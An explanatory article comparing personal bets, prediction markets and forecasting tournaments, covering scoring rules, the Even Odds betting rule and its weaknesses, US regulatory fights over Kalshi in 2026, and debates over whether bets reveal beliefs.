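# Personal bets, prediction markets and forecasting tournaments compared

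## What are personal bets, prediction markets and forecasting tournaments?

Personal bets, prediction markets and forecasting tournaments are ways for people who disagree about an uncertain event to put numbers on their beliefs and check them against what happens. A personal bet is a wager between named people who agree in writing on the odds, the stakes and how to settle it. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so anyone can read the price as a probability. In a forecasting tournament, which researchers also call a prediction poll, contestants state probabilities directly and receive scores once the outcomes are clear.

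All three depend on resolution, which means using rules written beforehand to decide whether the event happened. Suppose the question is whether a city's new tram line will open by the end of next year. If the mayor rides an empty tram along half the route on December 30, people who agree on those facts can still disagree about whether the line has opened. A usable question therefore specifies the test (paying passengers can travel the whole route on or before December 31) and the source used to decide it (the transit agency's timetable).

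### Ana and Ben

Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that the tram line will open on time. Ben thinks the chance is 50%.

If Ana and Ben bet, they have to agree on odds, the ratio of the two stakes. If Ana puts up $65, Ben puts up $35, and the winner takes the $100, the odds are 65 to 35. The implied probability is 65%, because at that probability neither side would expect to gain. Ana, who believes the probability is 80%, expects to gain $15 on average (an 80% chance of winning $35, less a 20% chance of losing $65). Ben, who believes it is 50%, also expects to gain $15, since he sees an even chance of winning $65 or losing $35. Both would find the bet favorable at any implied probability between 50% and 80%, and where they settle in that range depends on how they bargain. An onlooker who reads the terms can infer that Ana probably puts the chance above 65% and Ben below it, but won't learn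 their exact estimates unless they publish them.

In a prediction market, Ana and Ben don't need to meet. They trade a contract that pays $1 if the tram line opens on time and nothing if it doesn't. The price is usually read as a probability. The Pew Research Center, a US polling and data organization, for example, interprets 40 cents as a 40% chance. If the contract trades at 60 cents, Ana will want to buy because she thinks it is worth 80 cents. Ben thinks it is worth 50 cents, so he will want to sell it or, equivalently, buy the opposite contract for 40 cents, which he also values at 50. Their orders, along with everyone else's, move the price. On most exchanges they deal with other traders, but on some they deal with an automatic market maker that always quotes a price. The public sees a single price, perhaps 68 cents, but not the traders' names.

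In a tournament, Ana enters 80% and Ben enters 50%. Neither needs an opponent or any money. The organizers record both forecasts, usually combine everyone's into an aggregate forecast, and score each person when the question resolves. A plain average of Ana's and Ben's stated beliefs would be 65%, the same figure as in their bet, but they wouldn't have to agree to it as they did to the terms of the bet.

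### How to score a forecast

The most common formula is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the trams run on time, Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores 0.25. If they do not, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben gets 0.25 again, as a forecast of 50% always does. (Some studies add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure and makes the scale run from 0 to 2.)

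Why square the gap? With the plain gap, Ana would do best by exaggerating. Believing 80% and stating 80%, she would expect an average gap of 0.32, but stating 100% would bring it down to 0.20. Squaring removes the temptation. Suppose she believes the probability is *p* and states *q*. Her expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on what she states, and the squared term before it is zero only when *q* = *p*. She therefore gets her best expected score by stating exactly what she believes.

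A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. In Ana's case, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating 95% to look bold gives about 0.18. The proof assumes that she wants the best score on average, which is no longer true when only the top scorer wins a prize.

We can learn little about either of them from one question. Ana allowed a 20% chance of delay, so a late tram line would not prove her wrong. Over many questions, we can measure two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If Ana is well calibrated, about seven of every ten events to which she gives 70% should happen. Discrimination is how well her forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. If she gave an average of 75% to the events that happened and 30% to the rest, the 45-point difference is a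 simple measure of her discrimination.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose a forecaster gives every team in a basketball league a 50% chance in every game. Each game has one winner and one loser, so exactly half of those forecasts come true, but they don't help anyone tell which team will win. Suppose a second forecaster gives 60% to every team that goes on to win and 40% to every team that goes on to lose. Her calibration is poor, since her 60% events happen every time, but she picks every winner. Her Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.25 because lower scores are better. Anyone who noticed the pattern could also correct her forecasts by reading 60% as near certainty, but no such correction would make the identical 50% forecasts informative. So when a market's operator reports that contracts at 70 cents pay off 70% of the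 time, that is evidence of good calibration, but it doesn't show how well the market discriminates between events that will happen and events that won't.

### Where the methods came from

Betting is by far the oldest of the three. In 1503 people bet on who would become pope, and contemporaries already considered the practice old. Traders on Wall Street were betting on US elections by the 1880s. The modern prediction market dates from 1988, when the University of Iowa opened the Iowa Electronic Markets for that year's presidential election. In the 1990s Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, proposed that people bet on disputed scientific questions, so that the price would reflect informed opinion and those who made confident false claims would lose money.

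In 2003 the US Defense Department announced a market on political events in the Middle East, then canceled it almost immediately after critics called it a futures market in terrorism. A year later the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates US derivatives, approved its first prediction market as an exchange. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued in a statement that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making," according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026).

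The largest test of forecasting tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, had teams of researchers compete to forecast world events. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts without trading, emerged in the same decade.

Two newer companies now dominate public trading. Polymarket, which settles trades in cryptocurrency, opened in 2020, and Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the CFTC, opened in July 2021. In the fall of 2024, Kalshi won the right in court to list contracts on US elections, over the CFTC's objections, and a much wider range of contracts followed.

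### The public markets in late 2026

These markets are now very large, but estimates of their trading volume differ widely. Sieroty (2026), in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, reports an estimate by the financial firm Macquarie that consumers traded a record $30.8 billion in November 2026, including $20.1 billion on Kalshi. The total was almost six times that of a year earlier. Macquarie's estimate implies about $25 billion for October, but *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (Basis Desk, 2026) relays a figure nearly five times as high for that month from the investment firm a16z crypto.

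Trading volume does not necessarily measure the money at risk. In a Pew analysis, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, Radde (2026) found that monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May to $53 billion in July. According to an earlier Pew analysis that used the same data supplier and was reprinted by Puresource News, each contract is counted at its $1 face value, whatever the buyer paid. Someone who spends $5 on a hundred contracts at 5 cents therefore adds $100 to the total. Volume figures are useful for tracking growth within one series but of very little use for comparing two series.

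Most of the money goes on sports. In Macquarie's November figures, sports made up 61% of the $30.8 billion. That $18.8 billion was slightly more than Americans staked with online sportsbooks that month. At Kalshi, the share of sports fell from 91% at the beginning of the year to 58% because other categories grew faster. Sports volume across the industry still nearly quadrupled in a year.

Not all of the remainder is of public interest either. The *Asterisk* essay, by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, found that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80% of Polymarket's volume. It reviewed roughly 194,000 markets on the two platforms, from January 2024 to early March 2026, and selected 6,797 as potentially useful to people other than the bettors, such as markets on wars, tariffs or interest rates. The selection relied on one person's criteria and on AI tools,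 so another analyst might well choose differently. The selected markets traded only about $466 million a month, at a time when Pew's count for the two platforms combined was many billions.

Elections, which made these companies famous, come in bursts. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts trading on the 2026 midterms at $2.7 billion, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. Trading on the 2028 presidential race had already reached $3.1 billion.

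The legal position in the United States is unsettled because regulators disagree about sports contracts. A contract on a ball game could be a financial derivative, which one federal agency regulates for the whole country, or a sports bet, which every state can license, tax or ban. The CFTC considers it a derivative. Its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposal from June, notes that federal law counts as a "swap" a contract that pays out on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence," and claims exclusive jurisdiction. It also distinguishes exchanges, where traders' offers set the odds, from sportsbooks, where the company typically sets them. Many states reply that a customer who backs a team on Kalshi is placing a sports bet, however the platform arrives at the price.

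Appeals courts have disagreed. In April 2026 the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey, according to Michigan Public's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). On August 28 the Ninth Circuit let Nevada apply its gambling laws to Kalshi's sports contracts. The judges thought the contracts were unlikely to qualify as swaps, according to *Hedge or Bet*, by the law firm Proskauer. By early November three circuits had split two to one, and three petitions were waiting at the Supreme Court, according to Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have urged the justices to take New Jersey's case, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*. Utah went furthest. Its prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies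 in late October, a day after the CFTC had sued the state. Within a month the prosecutors had moved to drop the charges, according to Gouker (2026), in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*.

The CFTC approved a final rule on December 4, 2026. An older regulation had barred contracts on gaming, war, terrorism and assassination. According to Sieroty, the new rule allows most sports contracts, but not those on player injuries, referees' decisions or school sports, and it prohibits contracts on casino-style games of chance. It takes effect 60 days after official publication. Kalshi has told the Ninth Circuit that the change undermines the August ruling, which relied heavily on the old regulation. The change may help the company in Nevada, but a federal agency's rule cannot by itself settle whether Congress meant to displace state gambling law. As of early December, the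 Supreme Court had not announced that it would take up the question.

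## How do two people settle the terms of a bet?

Any odds between 50% and 80% would suit both Ana and Ben, so the odds they agree on establish only that Ana's probability is higher than that figure and Ben's is lower. They have to settle how to divide the expected gain, which totals $30 on a $100 pot whichever of these odds they choose. If Ana pays $55 for her side of the bet, she expects to gain $25 and Ben expects to gain $5. At $75, these gains are reversed.

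The obvious compromise is to set the odds at the average of the two people's probabilities, which gives both the same expected gain. Halmeš (2025) posted a calculator for finding such bets in *Jakub Halmeš's Shortform*. One reader doubted that equal gains make a bet "fair", since both sides prefer any odds between their two probabilities to no bet, and a dollar may matter more to one than to the other.

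### Haggling and even money

Betting at the average works well only if both people tell the truth, and each has a reason not to. Suppose Ana thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and Ben thinks 50%. They agree to write down their probabilities and use the midpoint to price a bet that pays Ana $100 if the event happens. If Ana finds out that Ben will write 50%, she can write 52% instead of 80%. The price then drops from $65 to $51, which raises her expected gain from $15 to $29 and cuts Ben's to $1. Similarly, if Ben knows that Ana will write 80%, he can write 78% to raise the price. If both shade their numbers, Ana might write 55% and Ben 70%. Ben would then appear to think the event more likely than Ana does, and a bet that both wanted may fall through.

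This is a general problem with bargaining. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied two people trying to trade a single object when each privately knows what it is worth to them. Their theorem, as described in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017), rules out any procedure that is voluntary, needs no outside money, rewards honesty and completes every trade worth making. A bet is close to such a trade, so a rule that keeps Ana and Ben honest will have to waste some of the $30.

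Many people avoid haggling by insisting on even money. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2007), described people who were "sure" that a Democrat would win in 2008 but turned down a bet at 100 to 1 and offered even odds instead. Perhaps they were holding out for a better deal, thought that only equal stakes were fair, or found even money the easiest terms to agree on. Caplan's favorite explanation was that people become less sure of themselves once money is involved. He doubted that holding out is clever bargaining, because it usually results in no bet. Someone who really is 99% sure would still do very well at 5 to 1.

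At even money, Ana gets the whole $30 of expected gain, since Ben, at 50%, expects to gain nothing. Equal stakes only suit people whose beliefs are on opposite sides of 50%, so if Ben's belief were 60%, he would refuse them, although he and Ana would still be 20 points apart.

### The Even Odds rule

*Even Odds* (Garrabrant, 2014), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a rule under which neither person gains by lying. Ana gives probability *p* that the line opens on time, and Ben gives probability *q* that it does not. Here *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5. Both can expect to gain from a bet when *p* + *q* is more than 1. If Ana stakes *f* and Ben stakes *g*, Ana expects to gain *pg* − (1 − *p*)*f*, and Ben expects to gain *qf* − (1 − *q*)*g*.

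Garrabrant's test of fairness is that these two amounts are equal. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives

(1 + *p* − *q*)*g* = (1 + *q* − *p*)*f*.

So the stakes must be *f* = (1 + *p* − *q*)*h* and *g* = (1 + *q* − *p*)*h* for some amount *h*. These add up to 2*h*, so *h* is half the pot. Ana's share of the pot, which is the implied probability, is (1 + *p* − *q*)/2, halfway between her probability and Ben's. Fairness therefore fixes the odds but not the amount of money bet.

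Honesty fixes the amount. Suppose Ana believes *p* but says *r*. Substituting the stakes into her expected gain and simplifying gives

(2*p* − 1 − *r* + *q*) × *h*(*r*).

The bracket shrinks as *r* rises, because a higher stated probability gets her worse odds. If the pot were the same size whatever she said, she would understate her belief. The pot therefore has to grow with *r*, at just the rate that makes *r* = *p* her best choice. Setting the derivative to zero at that point gives

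(*p* + *q* − 1) × *h*′(*p*) = *h*(*p*),

and the solution is that *h* is proportional to *p* + *q* − 1, the gap between the two beliefs. The same argument applied to Ben shows that the constant cannot depend on either person's forecast. Call it *d*. Then

*f* = *d*(*p* + *q* − 1)(1 + *p* − *q*) = *d*(*p*² − (1 − *q*)²),

*g* = *d*(*p* + *q* − 1)(1 + *q* − *p*) = *d*(*q*² − (1 − *p*)²).

Neither stake can exceed *d*, so the two people can choose *d* as a cap on what either might lose. With a cap of $100, Ana stakes 100 × (0.64 − 0.25) = $39 and Ben stakes 100 × (0.25 − 0.04) = $21. The implied probability is 39/60, or 65%, and each expects to gain $9.

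The table shows what happens if Ana, who believes 80%, says something else while Ben stays at 50%.

| Ana says | Ana stakes | Ben stakes | Implied probability | Ana's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $11 | $9 | 55% | $5 |
| 70% | $24 | $16 | 60% | $8 |
| 80% | $39 | $21 | 65% | $9 |
| 90% | $56 | $24 | 70% | $8 |
| 100% | $75 | $25 | 75% | $5 |

Her expected gain is *d* times ((*p* + *q* − 1)² − (*r* − *p*)²). The first square depends on how far apart the two beliefs are, and the second reflects her loss from misstating hers. At this cap, misstating her belief by 10 points in either direction lowers her expected gain by $1, whatever Ben says.

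We can see why this works by treating the bet as a stack of small ones, each with a $2 pot, at prices of 50.5%, 51.5% and so on up to 79.5%. Ana and Ben each expect to make money on all thirty. Together, the small bets make a $60 pot at an average price of 65%, the same as the original bet. If Ana says 90%, she adds ten small bets at prices above 80% and expects to lose money on each. If she says 70%, she gives up ten that she expected to make money on.

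One of Garrabrant's commenters found a version that is much easier to remember, in which each person pays the other their own Brier score times *d*. If the line opens on time, Ana pays Ben $4 and Ben pays Ana $25, so she gains $21. If it doesn't, she pays $64 and receives $25, so she loses $39. Ana's forecast affects only what she pays, and she minimizes that on average by saying what she believes.

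### More than two people

The Brier version extends easily to a group. Each person receives her own score (counted so that higher is better) minus the average score of everyone else. These payments always sum to zero, so nobody has to subsidize the bet. Kilgour and Gerchak proposed such payments in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), a decade before Garrabrant's post, with betting among several people as one application.

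Suppose Cara joins and says 65%. With *d* still at $100, if the line opens on time, Ben pays $16.88, of which Ana gets $14.63 and Cara $2.25. If it doesn't, Ana pays $30.38, and Cara again gets $2.25. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) shows that anyone whose forecast falls in a certain range between the others' can make this riskless profit. Cara still does best on average by stating her belief, and she can't aim for the middle without knowing what the others will say. But she receives money because her forecast falls between theirs, even if she knows nothing about trams. The paper offers alternative rules that let the organizer keep that money.

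Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, let each person also choose how much to wager. A person's result is her wager times the difference between her score and the group's average, which is weighted by wager. Nobody can gain by splitting a wager among fake accounts. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, point out that the guarantee of honesty assumes people wouldn't change their minds on seeing one another's forecasts. Their version for combining language models' forecasts doesn't need this assumption, but its operator may have to cover a limited loss.

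### Weaknesses of the rule

The most common complaint is that the bets are too small. Ana and Ben were each willing to risk $100, but they staked only $60 between them. People whose probabilities are closer together bet even less. At 55% and 45%, they would each stake $10 and expect to gain $1. One of Garrabrant's readers tried the rule in a betting thread and reported that two prominent users refused to use it again because their bet was much smaller than they expected. The rule also does little to discourage exaggeration near 0% or 100%. With a $100 cap, someone who believes 99% loses about one cent on average by saying 99.999%.

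Larger groups have the same trouble. In an example from Rupert Freeman's doctoral thesis, four people with beliefs of 10%, 20%, 50% and 70% wager $1 each under the rule of Lambert and colleagues, and none of them can lose more than 36 cents. The thesis proves that any fixed payment rule that is voluntary, rewards honest forecasts and needs no subsidy must leave some mutually attractive bets unmade. Roughly, this is because two people who disagree must trade at a price between their beliefs, and if they bet all their money, at least one of them can get a better price by moving her forecast toward the other's. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017), in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, developed an auction that leaves less of the wagered money unused in practice.

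Another option is to replace fixed payoffs with a lottery, as Chen, Liu and Wang (2018) do in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*. Ana and Ben would each put in the full $100, and if the line opened on time, Ana would get a 60.5% chance of winning all $200, for the same average gain of $21. I suspect few people would like this, since Ben could be wrong about the trams and still win the whole pot.

For honesty to be the best strategy, the cap must also be fixed beforehand. If two people name different caps, Garrabrant advises using the lower one, but that gives Ana a reason to lie about hers. At 80%, she can lose at most 64% of the cap (when Ben is certain that the line will be late), so if she is willing to lose $100, she can safely announce a cap of $156. If Ben's cap is at least as high, her expected gain rises from $9 to $14. If she also says 70% instead of 80%, she can lose at most 49% of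 the cap, so she can announce $204 and expect to gain about $16. Freeman's thesis gives a similar example, in which someone who inflates their budget can gain by misstating their belief as well.

A cruder trick is to change the stakes after the rule has set them. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* (2025), another LessWrong post, gives an example. Ana learns that Ben's probability is 50% and gives hers as 55%. The rule sets stakes of $5.25 for her and $4.75 for him. She says the bet is too small to be worth the trouble and suggests multiplying both stakes by seven. She now risks $36.75, less than the $39 she would have risked by answering honestly, but her expected gain is $19.25 instead of $9. Ben's expected gain falls from $9 to $1.75, but he may well agree because it is still positive. The post recommends agreeing on the cap before anyone mentions a probability, and preferably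 using the same cap for every bet.

The trick works because good odds are easy to notice and the amount of money is easy to overlook. In the post's example, you think an event is 80% likely and can accept only one of two bets. Tom asks you to risk 3 parts to win 2, Ophelia asks you to risk 3 parts to win 1, and neither tells you the amounts. Of 34 people in two chat groups, 18 chose Tom, none chose Ophelia, and only five answered that they couldn't tell. Those five were right, because the better bet depends on the amounts. If you risk $6 to win $4 from Tom, you expect to gain $2, but if you risk $36 to win $12 from Ophelia, you expect to gain $2.40.

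Wei Dai, commenting on Garrabrant's post, pointed out that leftover money causes another problem. After the first bet, Ana still has $61 of her $100 and Ben has $79 of his, so they could bet again. If they expect to negotiate a second bet, each has a reason to misreport their first forecast slightly in preparation for it. A promise to make only one bet would solve this if both could be trusted to keep it.

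### Quoting two prices

Traders have a simpler method, which another of Garrabrant's commenters learned at a finance internship. One person names a price at which he will buy a $1 contract and a higher price at which he will sell it, and the other chooses which trade to make. Suppose Ben offers to buy at 45 cents or sell at 55. Ana buys at 55, expecting to gain 25 cents on each contract, while Ben expects to gain 5.

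The gap between the two prices protects Ben. If he had to name a single price and let Ana pick her side, he would be safe only at 50 cents, where he expects to gain nothing. He keeps his quote near his real belief because he doesn't know which side she will take. If he quoted 65 and 75 in the hope of selling to her at a high price, and she believed 40%, she would sell him contracts for 65 cents that he thinks are worth 50. Once he knows that she thinks the event is more likely than he does, that risk disappears and he can raise both prices. The method is easy to use and lets people trade as many contracts as they like, but it discourages misstatement only while the person quoting doesn't know the direction of the disagreement.

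### Putting the bet in writing

Like any forecasting question, the written terms need a test, a source and a deadline, along with the odds and stakes. They should also cover awkward cases, such as the agency canceling the project in June or no longer publishing timetables. The two people can't anticipate everything, so it helps to name a judge who has no money on the outcome and whose decision both accept as final.

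Payment needs some security too, above all at long odds. One commenter on Caplan's post answered a 100-to-1 challenge by telling his opponent to bet $50,000, and cheerfully admitted that he didn't have the $5 million he would owe if he lost. Even a modest doubt matters. If Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben won't pay up, her expected gain under the Even Odds rule falls from $9 to $7.32. Lambert and colleagues have everyone pay into a common pot at the start, and in Garrabrant's story a third person simply picks up the cash and holds it. For Ana and Ben, with Cara as judge, the whole agreement could be quite short:

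> Ben pays Ana $21 if paying passengers can travel the whole tram route on or before December 31, according to the transit agency's timetable. Otherwise Ana pays Ben $39. A temporary closure after opening day does not change the result. If the agency cancels the project, Ana loses at once. If it publishes no timetable, Cara decides from local news reports. Cara settles any dispute, and her decision is final. She holds both stakes and pays the winner by January 15.

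## Does betting, or refusing to bet, show what someone believes?

Ana's signature on that agreement suggests that she puts the chance of an on-time opening above 65%. Many advocates of public betting go further. They argue that people who have to pay for their mistakes will say what they really think, and that people who refuse to bet probably don't believe what they are saying.

The best-known version comes from Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). Nate Silver, whose election forecasts then appeared in the New York Times, had offered a critic a bet on that year's presidential race. The newspaper's public editor called the offer inappropriate, partly because it would help critics who wanted to portray him as a partisan. Tabarrok answered that Silver didn't need to back Obama. Silver's model implied odds of between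 3 and 4 to 1, and at those odds he should have been willing to take either side, so he could have picked one by tossing a coin.

A bet is a "tax" in Tabarrok's sense because it costs insincere people more than sincere ones. Suppose a pundit says an event is 80% likely but believes it is 50% likely, and has to bet at the odds he stated. He risks $80 to win $20, so by his own estimate he loses $30 on average. A pundit who believes the 80% figure expects to break even.

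Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2021) claims that bets also clarify disputes and make errors more expensive. Clarifying a dispute doesn't require placing a bet. One Econlib reader observed that friends who try to write terms precise enough to bet on often discover that they agree.

Robin Hanson compares bets with arguments. People spend time and effort arguing because they want to persuade. The defense of his view in the discussion of his post *Bets Argue* at Overcoming Bias is that money can persuade too, since people with stronger beliefs will generally bet more. Critics there doubted that strong belief is much evidence. One compared an engineer who draws a circuit and bets that it works with an engineer who draws a circuit and supplies the analysis. Another pointed out that suicide bombers stake their lives on what they believe. These are good objections to treating a bet as proof of the claim,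 but they don't count against the more modest idea that a bet shows sincerity.

### Betting against your own belief

Even that idea fails if the bettor is hedging, which means betting to offset a possible loss elsewhere. Dana, for example, owns a café beside the last tram stop. Like Ana, she thinks the line has an 80% chance of opening on time. She will make $40,000 the following year if it does, but only $10,000 if it doesn't. She buys 10,000 contracts against an on-time opening at 35 cents each, for a total of $3,500.

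If the line is late, the contracts pay $10,000 and she ends up with $16,500. If it opens on time, she has $36,500. By her own estimate each contract is worth only 20 cents, so she expects to lose $1,500 on the purchase. She may still want the contracts, as she wants fire insurance, because money matters more to her in a bad year. An onlooker would conclude from the bet that she puts the chance of delay above 35%, but she puts it at 20%.

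The economics blogger Noah Smith raised this problem in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). He had bet the economist Brad DeLong one pizza dinner against 50 that US inflation would exceed 5% by July 2015. He had also made the opposite bet with Patrick Chovanec, staking 25 dinners against one. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would collect 50 dinners and pay out 25. If it didn't, he would win one and lose one. He couldn't lose overall, so neither bet showed what he thought inflation would do. He said he wanted to publicize how low inflation was, go out for pizza and write blog posts.

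Tabarrok accepted the example but not the general conclusion. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he argued that most personal bets are too unusual to offset elsewhere. He had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, and nobody sells insurance against that. Financial hedging is also mainly a concern when the stakes are large. A $50 bet would do almost nothing for Dana's café, though it might console someone who dreads an election result, which is another kind of hedge that Smith mentions.

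In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. These odds imply a probability of 20%. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok wrote that he didn't think either side was bluffing, though he would side with Moll. If such growth made all five bettors much richer, MacAskill's side would collect when they needed the money least, so they would want better odds than their beliefs alone required. Their accepting these odds suggests that they put the chance well above 20%. Moll's side would lose only when they could most easily afford it, so they might accept these odds even if they put the chance slightly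 above 20%.

### Are investments better evidence?

Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, thinks we should judge people's beliefs by where they put most of their money. Smith quoted a tweet in which Cowen wrote that "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing." Cowen challenges Caplan by arguing that anyone who can foresee a fall in unemployment should be borrowing to buy stocks.

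In Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan replies that nobody can work out a stranger's opinions from her investments, and that Cowen changes his mind constantly but hasn't changed his financial strategy in years. He argues that people compartmentalize, so to learn what someone thinks about inflation, you have to get her to bet on inflation. In Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, he adds that an index fund is a bet on economic policy, the economy's resilience and the risk premium all at once, and only as they affect stock prices.

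His best reply is that market prices may already reflect his forecast. Suppose he expects unemployment to fall to 4%, and stock prices already reflect that. He then has no reason to buy stocks, but he can still make money by betting against anyone who expects unemployment to stay high. One of his readers objected that he would then have no information beyond what the market already reflects, and that his winnings would come from "finding a sucker." That may be true, but it bears on how original his forecast is rather than on whether he believes it.

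Cowen's stronger argument, made in his own post at Marginal Revolution, is that a small bet makes so little difference to someone's finances that she can place it for the pleasure of taking a side, much as people cheer for a team. He also notes an inconsistency in Caplan, who is known for a theory that people become more rational as their private stakes rise, yet relies on bets of $50 or $100 to find out what they think. Tabarrok replies that small bets do change what people say in practice, but he cites no study.

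One of Caplan's own wins supports Cowen's view. Caplan (2016) lists a $50 bet at even money in which the journalist Steven Pearlstein backed Ted Cruz to win the Republican nomination. A reader at Econlib (2016) wondered why anyone would accept those terms when a prediction market was paying 10 to 1. Someone who thought Cruz had a better than even chance could have bet the same $50 there to win $500. Pearlstein may not have known about the market or may have found it too much trouble to use, but it is hard to read his acceptance as a careful estimate that Cruz's chances were above 50%.

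### Reasons to refuse

Caplan thinks that people who refuse to bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about. Scott Sumner, another economist, rejected this in a December 2024 post at Econlib. Before that year's presidential election he gave Trump a 75% chance, while betting markets were at 60% to 65%, but he didn't bet. He could have expected to gain about $10 on a $50 bet, but he would have had to open an account and learn how the market worked. A large bet would have involved his wife's money as well as his own, and neither of them wanted the risk.

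Personal bets appealed to Sumner even less. He feels bad when he loses and feels bad for his friends when he wins. A stranger might not pay, and after a public win, people who disliked him would demand more bets. He also worries that betting encourages the idea that economics is mostly about prediction, when he thinks it is about choosing good policies. For example, he claims to know how to prevent big swings in national spending but not how to predict them, so a bet on next year's spending wouldn't test his claim.

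Accepting a bet can be good evidence of belief even when refusing one is almost no evidence of bluffing. Suppose half the people making a claim believe it and half are bluffing. If 90% of the believers refuse to bet, for reasons like Sumner's, and 99% of the bluffers refuse, the chance that someone who refuses is bluffing rises only from 50% to 52%. But someone who accepts is 91% likely to be sincere.

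A refusal is stronger evidence of bluffing when the terms offered are better. If a man says he is 99% sure, and a friend offers him even money with a trusted judge holding the stakes, perhaps only 30% of sincere people would refuse. A refusal would then make it 77% likely that he is bluffing. Eli Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, accepts that bets have drawbacks but thinks the expected winnings should often outweigh them, so onlookers can still learn something from a refusal.

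Dourado also worries that pressure to bet would push people into repeating conventional views, even though some badly supported claims turn out to be true. Cowen fears a "tax upon ideas" for much the same reason. Uneven odds solve part of the problem. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that all the experts are wrong would expect to lose money at even odds but make a profit at 15 to 1. She still has to find an opponent and accept what she believes is a 90% chance of losing in public.

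### What an offer tells the other side

Someone may also refuse a bet because the offer itself has changed his mind. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment, difficulty of using bets*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that a person who wants to bet may know something you don't. Economists call this adverse selection, where the people most eager to deal with you tend to be the ones you should avoid.

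Suppose Ben sincerely believes the line has a 50% chance of opening when Ana offers him the bet at 65%. He wonders whether she has a friend at the transit agency. If he thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she is offering because she knows the line will open, his probability should rise to about 67% (a third of 100% plus two-thirds of 50%). The bet is now a bad one for him, so he can turn it down even though his original belief was sincere. A reader at Econlib learned this as a teenager, when he lost three or four bets to his brother after feeling completely sure each time. He concluded that when his brother was willing to bet, his brother was probably right.

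Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) that under certain conditions this suspicion would prevent betting. Their no-trade theorem applies to people who started with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned privately. They have already made every deal they want for insurance or similar reasons, and they care only about the payoffs. If it is common knowledge that all of them are rational and willing to make a new bet (each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on), none of them can expect to gain from the bet.

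To see why, take all the situations in which both Ana and Ben would accept the bet. Whatever Ana wins, Ben loses. If they started with the same probabilities for those situations, their average gains must add up to zero, so they can't both expect a profit. Anyone who dislikes risk would then refuse, because the bet offers nothing in return for the risk.

People do bet, so some of these conditions must fail. Ana and Ben may have read the same reports but judge them differently because they started with different views. Most of Caplan's opponents seem to have been in this position, since they were arguing about public facts. People also doubt one another's rationality. According to Tabarrok, both of Smith's opponents thought he was an idiot for making his inflation bets, so they had little reason to ask what he knew. People also have other reasons to bet, as Dana does because she wants to insure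 her café and Smith did because he wanted pizza. In public markets, better-informed traders can profit from people who trade for reasons unrelated to information.

### Bryan Caplan's record

Caplan's own bets are the usual evidence that betting identifies good judgment. At the start of January 2021 he had 21 wins and no losses, and he expected a 22nd win within two weeks. The economist David Henderson conceded another bet, on college enrollment, in January 2022 (Henderson 2022). By early 2023 Caplan had won 24 in a row, according to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

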